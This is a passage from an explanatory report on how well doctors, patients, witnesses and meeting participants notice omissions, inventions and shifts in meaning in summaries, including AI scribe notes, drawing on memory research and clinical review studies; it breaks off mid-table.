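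Some of the thieves may have noticed changes and kept quiet. They objected to one of 87 changes during the interview but identified 26 percent afterwards. The innocent groups objected to 12 and 14 percent during the interview and identified 31 and 36 percent afterwards. A thief who wants to seem consistent has a motive not to argue about details. A patient might also keep quiet to avoid contradicting her doctor.

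People can also correct an error without suspecting that anyone else made it. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and gave them 20 statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses." Participants marked their answers on a line from "disagree" to "agree." While one experimenter kept them busy, another used hidden stickers to alter three of their answers. The first experimenter then went through the answers with them and asked for an explanation of each.

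Stille's participants corrected 61 percent of the altered answers. But only three people said during the discussion that the answers weren't theirs, and another five became suspicious by the end. The rest apologized for misreading the statement or marking the wrong end of the line. Most experiments on choice blindness test whether people notice a trick, but for a medical note it is enough that they correct the error, and by that standard the participants did fairly well.

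But only 17 percent of their corrections returned to the original mark, and 64 percent were off in the direction of the altered answer. The false answer seems to have influenced people even when they rejected it.

When participants didn't correct a changed answer, they sometimes found a way to interpret it as true. One participant's answer to the statement that the older man jumped into the car and drove away had been moved to the middle of the scale. The participant explained that the man did jump in, but someone else was driving. Dr. Lee might likewise accept an inaccurate sentence in her draft if she can find a way to read it as true.

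### Fifteen signed police statements

*From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 British police interviews with the handwritten statements based on them. The interviews, taken from an evaluation published in 2001, were with witnesses and victims, mostly of theft. The officer wrote each statement, and the interviewee signed it as an accurate record.

All 15 statements contained errors. Adding up the team's counts gives 520 omissions, 252 details that the witness had never mentioned, 209 distortions and 10 contradictions. Just over half of the errors were omissions, a smaller share than in most audits of AI scribes but a larger one than in the census. Depending on the statement, the officer left out between 0.58 and 51.81 percent of the details. Thirteen statements contained details that the witness had never mentioned, although 105 of the 252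 were in a single statement.

Some of the errors resemble those found in audits of AI notes. A "few of the lads" was reframed as a "gang of youths." One statement has the witness recalling a conversation they had said they couldn't hear. Another contains an assurance that nothing obstructed the witness's view, which nobody had mentioned in the interview. Such an assurance makes a statement more useful in court, much as recording an examination that never came up can make a medical note look complete. The omissions included a witness's remark that they hadn't seen any damage.

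The statements averaged 66 errors each, but Milne's team didn't test what the witnesses noticed, and someone might sign a flawed statement for reasons other than failing to notice its errors. A witness may have signed without reading it closely. Another may have read it and disliked "gang of youths" but thought it too minor to make the officer rewrite the page. Witnesses may also have accepted the omissions because they assumed that the officer knew which details a court would need.

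Some of the additions may have been true. If an officer wrote that the suspect had brown hair, and he did, the witness would have had little reason to object, even though the hair never came up in the interview. Milne's team counted such details as errors because they were comparing the statement with the interview, while the witness was probably comparing it with the event.

The final count would leave out any errors that a witness pointed out and the officer corrected, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the statements. But witnesses signed statements that still contained errors, so the check failed to remove them. Whether the witnesses overlooked or tolerated these errors makes little difference to anyone who later relies on the statements.

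### How a missed change can affect memory

An error that stays in the record may also alter what the reviewer remembers. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*, in which people receive false information about an event after it happens and later remember the event as if the information were true. Cochran (2015) describes a well-known example in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*. In 1974, Loftus and Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, those who had read "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, though there was none.

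The false information can also come from a doctored version of the person's own account. Cochran calls the result *memory blindness*. He showed students a slideshow about the theft of a wallet and asked them ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, with answers on a 15-point scale. About 15 minutes later, he showed them their answers, three of which he had changed by four points. For example, a student's estimate of the thief's height might have changed from five feet ten to six feet. After another break, the students answered the same questions again.

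Their answers to the altered questions moved about one point on average towards the false version, while the other answers showed no overall shift. When an answer to an altered question changed, it moved towards the false version 81.5 percent of the time.

Half of the students saw the altered answers labeled as another participant's. Their memories shifted about as much as the other students' did, or somewhat more on one of Cochran's two measures. So people don't seem to be more influenced by a false record when they believe it is their own. A note by an AI scribe might affect a doctor's memory even if she never thinks of it as her own work. But Cochran couldn't tell which changes the students had noticed. Depending on how he counted, between 4 and 36 percent of them had some suspicion about the purpose of the study.

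Stille and colleagues separated the changes that participants had missed from those they had corrected. Participants answered a second questionnaire right after the discussion. On the items where they had missed a change, 68 percent of their answers had moved towards the false version and 2 percent had changed in some other way. Only 19 percent of the unaltered answers changed.

The 68 percent probably overstates how often a false memory replaced a true one. It includes people who switched from a definite answer to "don't know." Participants had also just defended the false answer aloud and may have wanted to be consistent. People are presumably more likely to miss a change to an answer they were unsure of, so some of these answers might have changed anyway. But if the altered record had no influence, it would be hard to explain why nearly all the changes went in the same direction.

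The effect also appeared in a second experiment that Cochran and colleagues published in 2016. People picked a suspect from a photo line-up, and the researchers later told them that they had picked someone else. Stille and colleagues report that 54 percent of those who didn't notice the switch later changed their choice. Of these, 57 percent chose the person from the false feedback, which is about 31 percent of everyone who missed the switch.

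Cochran describes an experiment closer to medicine, in which Merckelbach and colleagues (2011) had people rate 90 psychological symptoms from 0 to 4, then raised two of the ratings by two points and asked for more detail about those symptoms. A rating of "occasionally" for unpleasant thoughts might become "all the time." Both changes were accepted by 63 percent of participants, who a week later still rated those symptoms higher than others. If Ortiz's note exaggerated her headaches and she read it at home, she might describe them as worse at her next visit, confirming the software's error to Dr. Lee.

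Missing a change doesn't always have this effect. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale. The researchers then showed them some of their ratings, after changing three by three points each. The participants noticed 40.5 percent of these changes. Later they learned that some ratings had been false and tried to recall the originals. They gave the false rating in only 2.7 percent of cases, and came within one point of the original in 84.5 percent.

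The results probably differ from Stille's because these participants had a warning, and because they could look at the faces again and form the same opinion a second time. The experiment also suggests that people miss changes for reasons other than forgetting. Participants recalled the original rating about as well when they had missed the change as when they had noticed it. Perhaps they didn't compare the rating on the screen with their memory, or they trusted the screen more. Dr. Lee could likewise remember telling Ortiz that it was too early to name a cause and still approve a draft that names one.

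### Remembering what the AI wrote

A doctor who edits an AI draft may later lose track of which words are hers and which are the software's. Psychologists call this *source confusion*. According to a leading theory, people infer where a memory came from using details such as how the words looked or how much effort it took to think of them, rather than reading the origin from a stored label. These clues fade with time, and a fluent sentence from an AI may offer few of them to begin with.

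In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution. A chatbot helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say where the ideas and the wording had come from.

People had a 92 percent chance of correctly naming the source of an idea when they had come up with it and written the sentence themselves. The chance was 79 percent when the chatbot had helped with both steps, 64 percent when it had helped only with the sentence, and 38 percent, which is worse than guessing, when it had helped only with the idea. In that last case, people thought most of the time that the idea had been theirs alone. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

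An edited medical note can combine sources in the same way. Suppose Dr. Lee doesn't notice that the neurology referral is invented and rewrites the sentence to add the name of a clinic. The idea is then the AI's and the wording is hers, the combination that misled people most. A week later, she might believe the referral was her decision.

The experiment also included sentences that the participants had never seen. Participants claimed to remember 39 percent of those about problems they had worked on and 18 percent of those about unfamiliar problems. The sentences about familiar problems should have been fairly easy to reject, because the researchers had given each one an unusual name to make it distinctive. These results give some support to the guess of 0.3 for false recognition in the earlier model, at least for a reviewer who waits a week. But each participant had worked on 40 solutions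 and was trying to remember a writing task rather than a conversation.

Confusing the source of an idea is different from falsely remembering an event. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's idea about plastic waste for their own isn't remembering an event that never happened. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-edited images and videos did give people false recollections. With a summary of a conversation, though, the two mistakes can be hard to separate. If Dr. Lee remembers the referral from the draft but thinks she remembers it from the visit, she has confused two sources and also has a false memory of what she told Ortiz.

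## What do clinicians, patients and meeting participants catch?

The experiments on altered statements included almost no deletions. Studies of people who review medical drafts and reports do cover omissions. In three of them, the researchers had a list of the errors, and reviewers caught between about a third and two thirds of them. They caught omissions about as often as inventions and wrong details, but they had the source in front of them and didn't have to rely on memory. Reviewers in other studies probably did rely on memory, but they checked ordinary drafts whose errors nobody had counted, so we know what they noticed but not how much they missed.

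### Four errors in eighteen messages

American patients can message their doctors through an online portal, and in many hospitals AI now drafts the replies. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit and send the drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in all four drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

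Five of the 20 physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* noticed the missed ketoacidosis. No more than seven caught any one of the other three errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6 percent of the four errors, so about seven must have caught each error other than the ketoacidosis. Only one physician dealt with all four.

That works out to about 14 catches in 40 chances for the two factual errors and 12 in 40 for the two omissions. Fox and colleagues also say that physicians in the study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. But with only two errors of each kind, making one error slightly more obvious could have changed the comparison.

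The omissions also differ from Ortiz's missing pills. The software had left out a warning that a doctor would give, rather than something a patient had said, and the physician could work out from the patient's message that the warning was needed. The physicians therefore needed attention and medical judgment, but they didn't have to recall anything.

The physicians seem to have paid too little attention. Seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit is not reliable evidence of a careful check.

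After the exercise, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro's team suspects that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Dr. Lee would be in much the same position, since 4 of the 18 drafts in the exercise (22 percent) were faulty and the census of three scribes found errors in 31 percent of notes.

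### Reviewers with the source open

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software that flags possible errors in medical summaries. In their test, clinicians also reviewed some summaries without the flags, and those 38 reviews show what people can find unaided. Fourteen were of summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and 24 were of summaries of hospital records.

For each review, the clinician read the source and its AI summary, highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. GPT-5 had already labeled which omissions counted as real, using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered.

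The clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions (95 percent interval 41 to 60), even though they had the whole source in front of them. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document, probably far longer than Dr. Lee could spend on a note between patients. There were only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, and their individual rates were 70, 63 and 20 percent.

Only about 15 percent of the sentences they highlighted, an average of 33 per review, matched GPT-5's list of omissions. But people disagree about what belongs in a summary. When two clinicians separately labeled a sample of the conversations, sentence by sentence, their agreement on the omissions was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the false alarms and misses in the reviews may therefore be differences of opinion with GPT-5 rather than mistakes.

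Clinicians working without flags removed or rewrote 47 percent of invented sentences. This is the closest figure to a detection rate, and it is similar to the rate for omissions, but it measures edits. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would remove many inventions whether or not the clinician had noticed them. A clinician could also notice a harmless invention and leave it in.

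Many of the inventions were probably harmless. In one conversation from the same collection, a man with heart failure sees his doctor after a trip to the emergency room. The AI summary includes advice to monitor his blood pressure and report any changes, which nobody had mentioned. A doctor could easily overlook this addition, even with the transcript open, because it is reasonable advice for a patient with high blood pressure.

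Radiologists did somewhat better in Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. The team planted 64 errors in half of 100 Chinese emergency reports written by radiologists, then asked 12 other radiologists to proofread all 100. Twelve of the errors were omissions, such as a finding that appears in the body of the report but not in its conclusion. Eight were insertions, a category that includes wrong words as well as extra ones. The rest were mostly misspellings and confusions of left and right.

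| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 senior | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| 4 attending | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| 4 residents | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| All 12 | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) |

(These totals come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives one resident a rate of 25 percent for omissions, but in the detailed results no resident is below 42 percent.)

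The radiologists raised few false alarms, on 2 to 8 percent of the reports. A reader could find many of the errors by comparing one part of the report with another, such as when the body describes fluid in the sinuses but the conclusion reads "normal study." Dr. Lee lacks that advantage, because no contradiction in the draft about Ortiz would reveal that the answer about her pills is missing.

None of the three studies found omissions clearly harder to catch than other errors:

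| Study | What the reviewer could consult | Omissions | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | The patient's message | About 30% | About 35% (factual errors) |
| Bedi and colleagues | The full source | 50% | 47% (inventions removed or rewritten) |
| Shen and colleagues | The rest of the report | 62% | 63% (insertions) |

This is compatible with the argument that a missing point is harder to notice than an invented one, because that argument rests mainly on recall and these reviewers could check the source. If recall causes most of the difference, one would expect equal rates here. The equal rates don't prove that it does, because the studies are small and none compared reviewers with and without the source.

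AI reviewers, by contrast, are much worse at catching omissions than additions or alterations, even with the source available. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI reviewer a transcript and two notes to score, one correct and one with a single error. The reviewers scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. Citing Biro's result, Fox and colleagues suggest that this weakness is specific to AI reviewers. That may be right when people have the source in front of them, but Biro's result doesn't show how well people catch omissions from memory alone.

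### Doctors on their own visits

The physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues were much closer to Dr. Lee's position. Thirty-one of them tried an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They rated the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, but a quarter of them more than 21 hours after.

The physicians probably relied on memory, at least most of the time. The paper does not mention whether they could open a transcript, but it lists the time between visit and review as a possible source of bias and proposes comparing notes with transcripts in future work.

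Physicians reported omissions in 18 percent of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. In another 9.3 percent, the scribe had included something from the visit that didn't belong or had attributed it to the wrong person. The survey defined an omission as information the physician would have included if they had written the note without AI. This definition sensibly lets physicians decide what matters, but they can't report the omission of something they have forgotten.

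Each percentage is therefore the product of two unknown numbers, the share of notes with an error and the share of those errors that physicians noticed. If physicians noticed a third of both kinds of error, the true rates would be 54 percent for omissions and about 35 percent for hallucinations. If they noticed 21 percent of omissions and 63 percent of hallucinations, as in the starting case of the earlier model, the true rates would be 86 and 18 percent. The physicians' reports fit both possibilities equally well, so the ratio of 18 to 11.5 is weak evidence of which kind of error the scribe made more often, or by how much.

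False alarms have the opposite effect and inflate the number of reported omissions. A physician who knows from the chart that a patient once had a stroke might report that as an omission even if nobody mentioned it during the visit. Nobody checked the reports against a recording, so we can't tell how often this happened.

The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if it stayed in the note. They gave one of the top two ratings to 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions. Some omissions were trivial, but one note left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication, and another left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living.

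How much doctors edit is no better as a measure of what they catch. The scribe's vendor had editing figures for 960 notes from the trial, and physicians left 15 percent of these unchanged. Yet they found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the notes they rated. The two samples are different, but the gap suggests that physicians often reword notes they consider correct. The average share of words edited also ranged from 2 to 69 percent across physicians.

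Dutch general practitioners describe similar experiences. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 12 GPs and trainees for two days without a scribe and two with one. Most of the GPs said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary. Several found that essential information or risk factors were sometimes missing, and almost all said the scribe got the physical examination wrong. One kept taking notes because he couldn't rely on the software.

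The Dutch study also compared the clinical notes from the two periods. With the scribe, the section on the patient's own account was 15 percent longer, but the notes recorded 20 percent fewer symptoms. The scribe may have left out symptoms that the GPs didn't restore, although the GPs say they adjusted nearly everything. The difference could also arise because the two periods involved different patients with somewhat different complaints.

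In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 44 percent said they find errors in 10 to 30 percent of the notes. Forty-one percent correct nearly all their notes, while 16 percent correct a tenth of them or fewer. A GP in the last group may have an unusually good scribe, simple consultations or low standards, or may be missing a lot. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the GP may not know either.

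### What doctors report

To find out how well a scribe works, hospitals often ask doctors for feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, left in a scribe's app. The data covered 50,123 visits and 470 physicians over 16 months. Only 467 visits, or 0.93 percent, had a written comment.

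If these physicians noticed omissions as often as those at Davis did, they noticed them in about 9,000 notes, or 19 times the number of comments they left on all subjects combined. The comparison is rough because the two hospital systems may not have used the same product, but doctors evidently don't report most of what they notice. As Dai and colleagues point out, a physician may correct an error without reporting it.

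The comments also came from few physicians. Of the 470, 415 left none and one left 151. Complaints about sleep medicine made up 17 percent of the safety-related comments and seem to come mainly from a single specialist. If a dermatologist had commented as often, dermatology could have looked like a weak point for the scribe.

The comments still show what kinds of error occur. Medication problems were the largest group, at 18.5 percent of the safety-related comments, and included misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions. Another 15 percent were mostly about discussions missing from the note, such as the risks and benefits of an operation. A doctor is likely to remember having such a discussion, even if the details have faded. A short answer like Ortiz's would be easier to forget, so the comments may overrepresent large omissions.

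Missing information was also a common complaint in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected 147 pieces of feedback from ten physicians about AI summaries of patients' charts. The physicians reported missing information more often than hallucinations, but this doesn't mean omissions were easier to notice, since the summaries may have contained more of them. If a summary has five omissions and one hallucination, a physician who catches 40 percent of the omissions and every hallucination will still report twice as many omissions. The physicians were also reviewing summaries of written records, not of conversations they had taken part in.

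### Patients who read their notes

Patients were checking doctors' notes before AI scribes existed, because many American health systems let them read the notes online. In a survey published by Sigall Bell and colleagues in 2020, 21 percent of nearly 23,000 patients who had read at least one note in the previous year said they had found a mistake. Of those who found one, 42 percent considered it serious. The most serious mistakes often concerned diagnoses, medical history or medication.

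The 21 percent is a share of patients, not notes, and someone who read ten notes had ten chances to find a mistake. It also doesn't measure how many mistakes patients overlooked. The survey asked about mistakes in general, and some patients may not count a missing fact as a mistake.

Patients know things about themselves that their doctors don't. If a note wrongly says that Ortiz takes her blood pressure pills, she can correct it without remembering the conversation. This should make patients good at catching false statements about their own lives, including ones that a doctor would find plausible. This knowledge helps less with what the doctor said. If the note leaves out the warning about ibuprofen, Ortiz has only her memory of the visit to rely on.

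It also means that patients and auditors can count different things as errors. A patient who told the doctor the wrong year for an operation may later report the date as a mistake, though the note records what she said. Other patients may report a diagnosis as an error because they disagree with it. The police witnesses in the study by Milne and colleagues were in a similar position.

Some patients leave the checking to the doctor. Van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed 48 patients, some of whom worried that the scribe would miss sarcasm or facial expressions. Others weren't concerned about the quality of the notes because GPs review them before filing. A few GPs said they could use the summary to check with the patient that their notes were correct. If both happen in the same practice, patients and GPs could end up relying on each other to catch errors, unless the GP reads the summary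 with the patient.

### Seven people and their meetings

The best evidence on meetings comes from a small study at Microsoft. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025) asked seven employees to each bring the transcript of a meeting they had recorded one or two weeks earlier. A prototype turned each transcript into a short list of key points and tasks, and also into a longer recap that divided the whole meeting into chapters, with a running summary of each. The participants then tried to add what was missing, fix what was wrong and delete what they didn't need.

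Four of the seven were able to add a note or task to the short list, but three of them had to look at the transcript before they could think of anything to add. Asthana and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to add missing notes without going back to the transcript, and that this difficulty made them less likely to repair the software's omissions.

This fits the argument about recall, but it is weak evidence. The paper doesn't report whether the other three participants tried and failed or didn't try. Nobody had listed what the recaps left out, so we can't calculate a detection rate. The researchers were studying how to design a recap, and their prototype used much smaller language models than today's products do.

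Two participants noticed omissions that were large or personally important. One saw that the recap had nothing about a long discussion of what needed to be done, and remembered that it had ended with a decision to use the smaller dataset. Another added notes from memory about their own mistakes that they needed to correct. A colleague's passing remark would have been harder to notice if it were missing.

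Errors in the text itself seem to have been easier to catch. Four participants pointed out that the software had used the wrong pronoun for them, which they could see without remembering anything about the meeting. Six were comfortable adding to or editing the recap even when they were unsure or didn't clearly remember the details. Someone who corrects a summary from a vague memory may replace one error with another.

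The recap with chapters helped people remember more. One participant said the headings alone reminded them of much of the meeting, and three easily edited the chapters without the transcript. This resembles the experiment in which category names helped people recall words from a list. But the chapters also covered the whole meeting, so there were fewer omissions to catch.

### What a reviewer's silence is worth

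Suppose Dr. Lee reads a draft and has nothing to add. How likely is it that the draft is complete?

The answer depends on how often drafts have omissions and how often Dr. Lee notices them. In the census, 15.4 percent of notes had at least one omission. Biro's physicians caught about a third of the errors in their drafts. If both figures applied to Dr. Lee, 1,540 of 10,000 drafts would have an omission. She would catch 513 of these and pass the other 1,027, along with the 8,460 complete drafts. Of the 9,487 drafts she passed, 10.8 percent would still have an omission.

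Her review would thus have lowered the risk from 15.4 to 10.8 percent. If *p* is the share of drafts with an omission and *d* is the share of those that she catches, the general formula is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

When a reviewer reports no omission, the odds that the draft contains one fall to 1 − *d* times what they were before she read it, where *d* is the share of omissions she catches. If *d* is one third, the odds fall to two thirds of their earlier value.

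| Share of omissions caught | Still incomplete if 15.4% of drafts have an omission | Still incomplete if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (starting case of the earlier model) | 12.6% | 44.1% |
| 33% (Biro) | 10.8% | 40.0% |
| 50.4% (Bedi and colleagues) | 8.3% | 33.2% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 9.1% |

The second column of results is there because the census's strict panel probably undercounted omissions. If the true omission rate is higher, Dr. Lee's silence is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

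The detection rate is the weaker of the two inputs. Biro's physicians could see the patient's message, so a detection rate of a third may be too high for someone working from memory. It may also be too low for a doctor who checks a note soon after a memorable visit. The rate also varies between people. If each of the three clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues approved a draft from a scribe with the census's omission rate, the chance that the draft was incomplete would be about 5 percent for the clinician with the highest detection rate and 13 percent for the one with the lowest.

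The calculation also assumes that Dr. Lee never objects to a complete draft and that all omissions are equally easy to miss. If she wrongly reported an omission in a tenth of the complete drafts, she would pass fewer of them, and the share of passed drafts with an omission would rise from 10.8 to 11.9 percent. If she mostly catches the dangerous omissions, those that remain are less serious than the percentage suggests, but they may be more serious if she has forgotten the same answer that the scribe dropped.

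Finally, the calculation assumes one omission per draft, but the notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 3.8 omitted sentences. If a draft has three omissions and Dr. Lee has a one in three chance of catching each, independently of the others, she will notice none of them 30 percent of the time and all of them 4 percent of the time. In the remaining two thirds of cases, she will correct the draft and sign it with something still missing. A colleague who saw her corrections might well trust the note more because of them.

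## Do people notice when a summary shifts the meaning?

Dr. Lee told Maria Ortiz that her headaches might come from her blood pressure, but the draft leaves out the "might". Dr. Lee could easily miss the change. The experiment closest to Dr. Lee's situation is *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999), in which mothers checked altered transcripts of talks with their own children from memory. They flagged about two thirds of the passages whose content had changed, but only about a third of those that attributed words to the wrong speaker or disguised how an answer had come about. They also flagged more than a quarter of the unaltered passages.

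### Five kinds of reframing

- *A guess becomes a fact.* "I think you've got a little contusion," a British clinician said, but the note gives a contusion as a definite diagnosis. Fox and colleagues found this in a note that a clinician had written, so the habit is older than the software.
- *A prompted answer looks volunteered.* Ortiz mentioned her pills only because Dr. Lee asked. "Ms. Ortiz reported that she had stopped her pills" would be true, but it would hide the question.
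- *A remark goes to the wrong person.* In the census of three scribes, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. In the note, the clinician gives that advice during the visit.
- *A plan or an option becomes an event.* An ECG that reception still had to arrange appears in one note as done in clinic that day. In another, a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. The thumb splint that a doctor suggested and immediately withdrew also belongs here.
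- *The tone or emphasis changes.* A clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently, and the note attaches it to the instructions for routine booking.

The kinds can overlap. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, includes "viewpoint distortion," in which a summary presents something a person said as fact. In Ortiz's note, "The pills caused dizziness" would be an example, because it leaves out the speaker and makes her explanation sound like an established side effect.

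### How often AI summaries do it

In the census by Fox and colleagues, the panel upheld 32 findings, from 11 consultations, in which a planned test was recorded as done. It upheld another 14, from four consultations, in which an option was recorded as a prescription or order. In ten more, an urgent warning was downgraded to routine follow-up. In another 18, all from a single consultation, a family illness was attributed to the wrong relative. These counts can include the same mistake twice, so they don't give a rate.

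The two reviews give a rough range for how often the notes recorded plans and possibilities as done or definite. The strict panel upheld 25 of the 552 proposed errors of this kind, or about one for every 23 notes. Some of the cases above came from other searches. The lenient reviewer upheld at least 63 percent of its sample in every category with enough cases to compare. At that rate, about 350 of the 552 would stand, or about six for every ten notes.

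Lost hedges are easier to study one sentence at a time. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite sentences from radiology reports and scientific papers. Another model then compared each rewrite with its original and judged which expressed more certainty.

| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, by model |
|---|---|
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5 to 26.8% |
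| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3 to 38.3% |
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5 to 64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3 to 75.3% |

When paraphrasing, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. One radiologist had suggested chronic lung disease as a possible cause of extra space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. The shifts also accumulated when a model paraphrased its own output. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. This matters when software condenses a note into a chart summary and then into a referral letter.

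These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary visit. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained wording such as "suggests," and people don't agree well on what counts as a shift. When 129 people compared pairs of texts from the study, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. They could see both versions, whereas a reviewer has only the summary and has to remember the conversation.

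Summaries of speech may drop words that show how sure the speaker was. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied 74 long Japanese videos about health. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" were rarer in AI summaries of the transcripts than in the originals, and so were words that express certainty. A statement with neither usually reads as firm, so removing both doesn't leave the meaning neutral.

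The summaries did make bad advice look better, at least to a language model. It misclassified one of the 64 misleading videos as sound when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. With the summaries, it was also more likely to label any video sound, so lost hedges can't be the whole explanation. The summaries also contained less emotional language, and technical terms and the names of institutions stood out more. The model that wrote them was small and is now old.

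Framing is harder to define than certainty, and the rates depend on the definition. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) gives a rate of 14.5 to 16 percent for most of the models it tested on media interviews and product reviews, and 34.5 percent for one small model. All of these models are out of date. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that news summaries by 27 models often had more framing than those written by people.

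The clearest examples of changed emphasis come from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took London social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's needs and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four models summarized both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women came from the models.

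Google's Gemma played down women's needs in its summaries. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one summary, a man went into the hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19." When the same person was described as a woman, the summary said she had "subsequent health complications." Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences on any of Rickman's measures, so the problem isn't common to all models. Both models date from 2024, and they summarized written notes, not conversations.

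Invented details explain hardly any of this. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the originals and found only 18 cases. Gemma had mostly replaced specific facts about women with vague ones. Each summary could therefore be true, and the social worker who knows Mrs. Smith would never see the version about Mr. Smith that makes the difference obvious.

### What people keep of the wording

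A reviewer who remembered the exact words could catch any of these changes, but people seldom remember exact words. Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 that people quickly forget the wording of a sentence but remember its meaning. Bruck and colleagues illustrate this kind of experiment with the sentence "A wealthy manufacturer sought out the young inventor." Within seconds, people can no longer tell it from a version in which the young inventor "was sought out by" the manufacturer, but they rarely accept a version in which the inventor sought out the manufacturer.

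Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, explains this by proposing that people have separate verbatim and gist memory traces but tend to use the gist, especially in free recall. In *Who said what and when?*, Hope, Gabbert and colleagues explain that cues resembling the original surface of an experience help people reach the verbatim trace, while cues that restore its meaning lead them to the gist.

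An AI summary is a cue of the second sort, since it puts the meaning in new words. If the theory is right, reading the draft will remind Dr. Lee more of what she meant than of what she said. She also can't treat unfamiliar wording as a warning, because nearly all the wording in a summary is new.

People do remember the exact wording of some remarks. In 1977, Janice Keenan, Brian MacWhinney and Deborah Mayhew tested people who had taken part in a lunchtime discussion. Participants best remembered the exact words of jokes, insults and figures of speech, which the researchers described as having high interactional content. Such remarks affect how the speaker and listener get on, partly through their wording. Participants had poor memory for the exact words of sentences without this content.

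Walter Kintsch and Elizabeth Bates found something similar that year with a lecture. Two and five days later, students could still tell sentences from the lecture apart from paraphrases, and they did best with jokes and asides. But when asked after five days to write down everything they remembered, they produced three or four sentences on average. So people can recognize wording they can't recall, and a transcript might remind them of wording that a summary doesn't contain.

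The hedge "might" in line 7 of Ortiz's visit is an ordinary word, the kind a doctor says many times a day, and it lacks the force of an insult. But removing it changes what Dr. Lee claimed, unlike switching the inventor sentence between active and passive, which keeps the meaning. Dr. Lee will probably remember the doubt as part of the gist if it drives the plan, as it does if she asks for two weeks of readings because she isn't sure. A doctor who thinks a bruise is obvious and says "I think" out of politeness probably won't remember saying it.

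### Mothers who checked their own conversations

Bruck and colleagues tested memory for conversations with a task similar to checking a draft. Twenty-four mothers each questioned their young child about a 20-minute play session that the mother hadn't seen. Three or four days later, each mother read 20 passages from the transcript of their conversation. Five were unchanged, five had altered content, and ten kept the content but changed the structure of the conversation. The mothers knew that some passages contained mistakes or deliberate changes.

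The content changes were large. In one altered version, a child who had said she didn't watch a movie said she had watched one about Santa Claus. Most structural changes swapped speakers or altered how an answer came about. One child had revealed bit by bit, under questioning, that she drew a horse with a sparkly crayon that belonged to the assistant. In the altered version, she offered it all at once.

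| Passage | Flagged as wrong | Error correctly explained |
|---|---|---|
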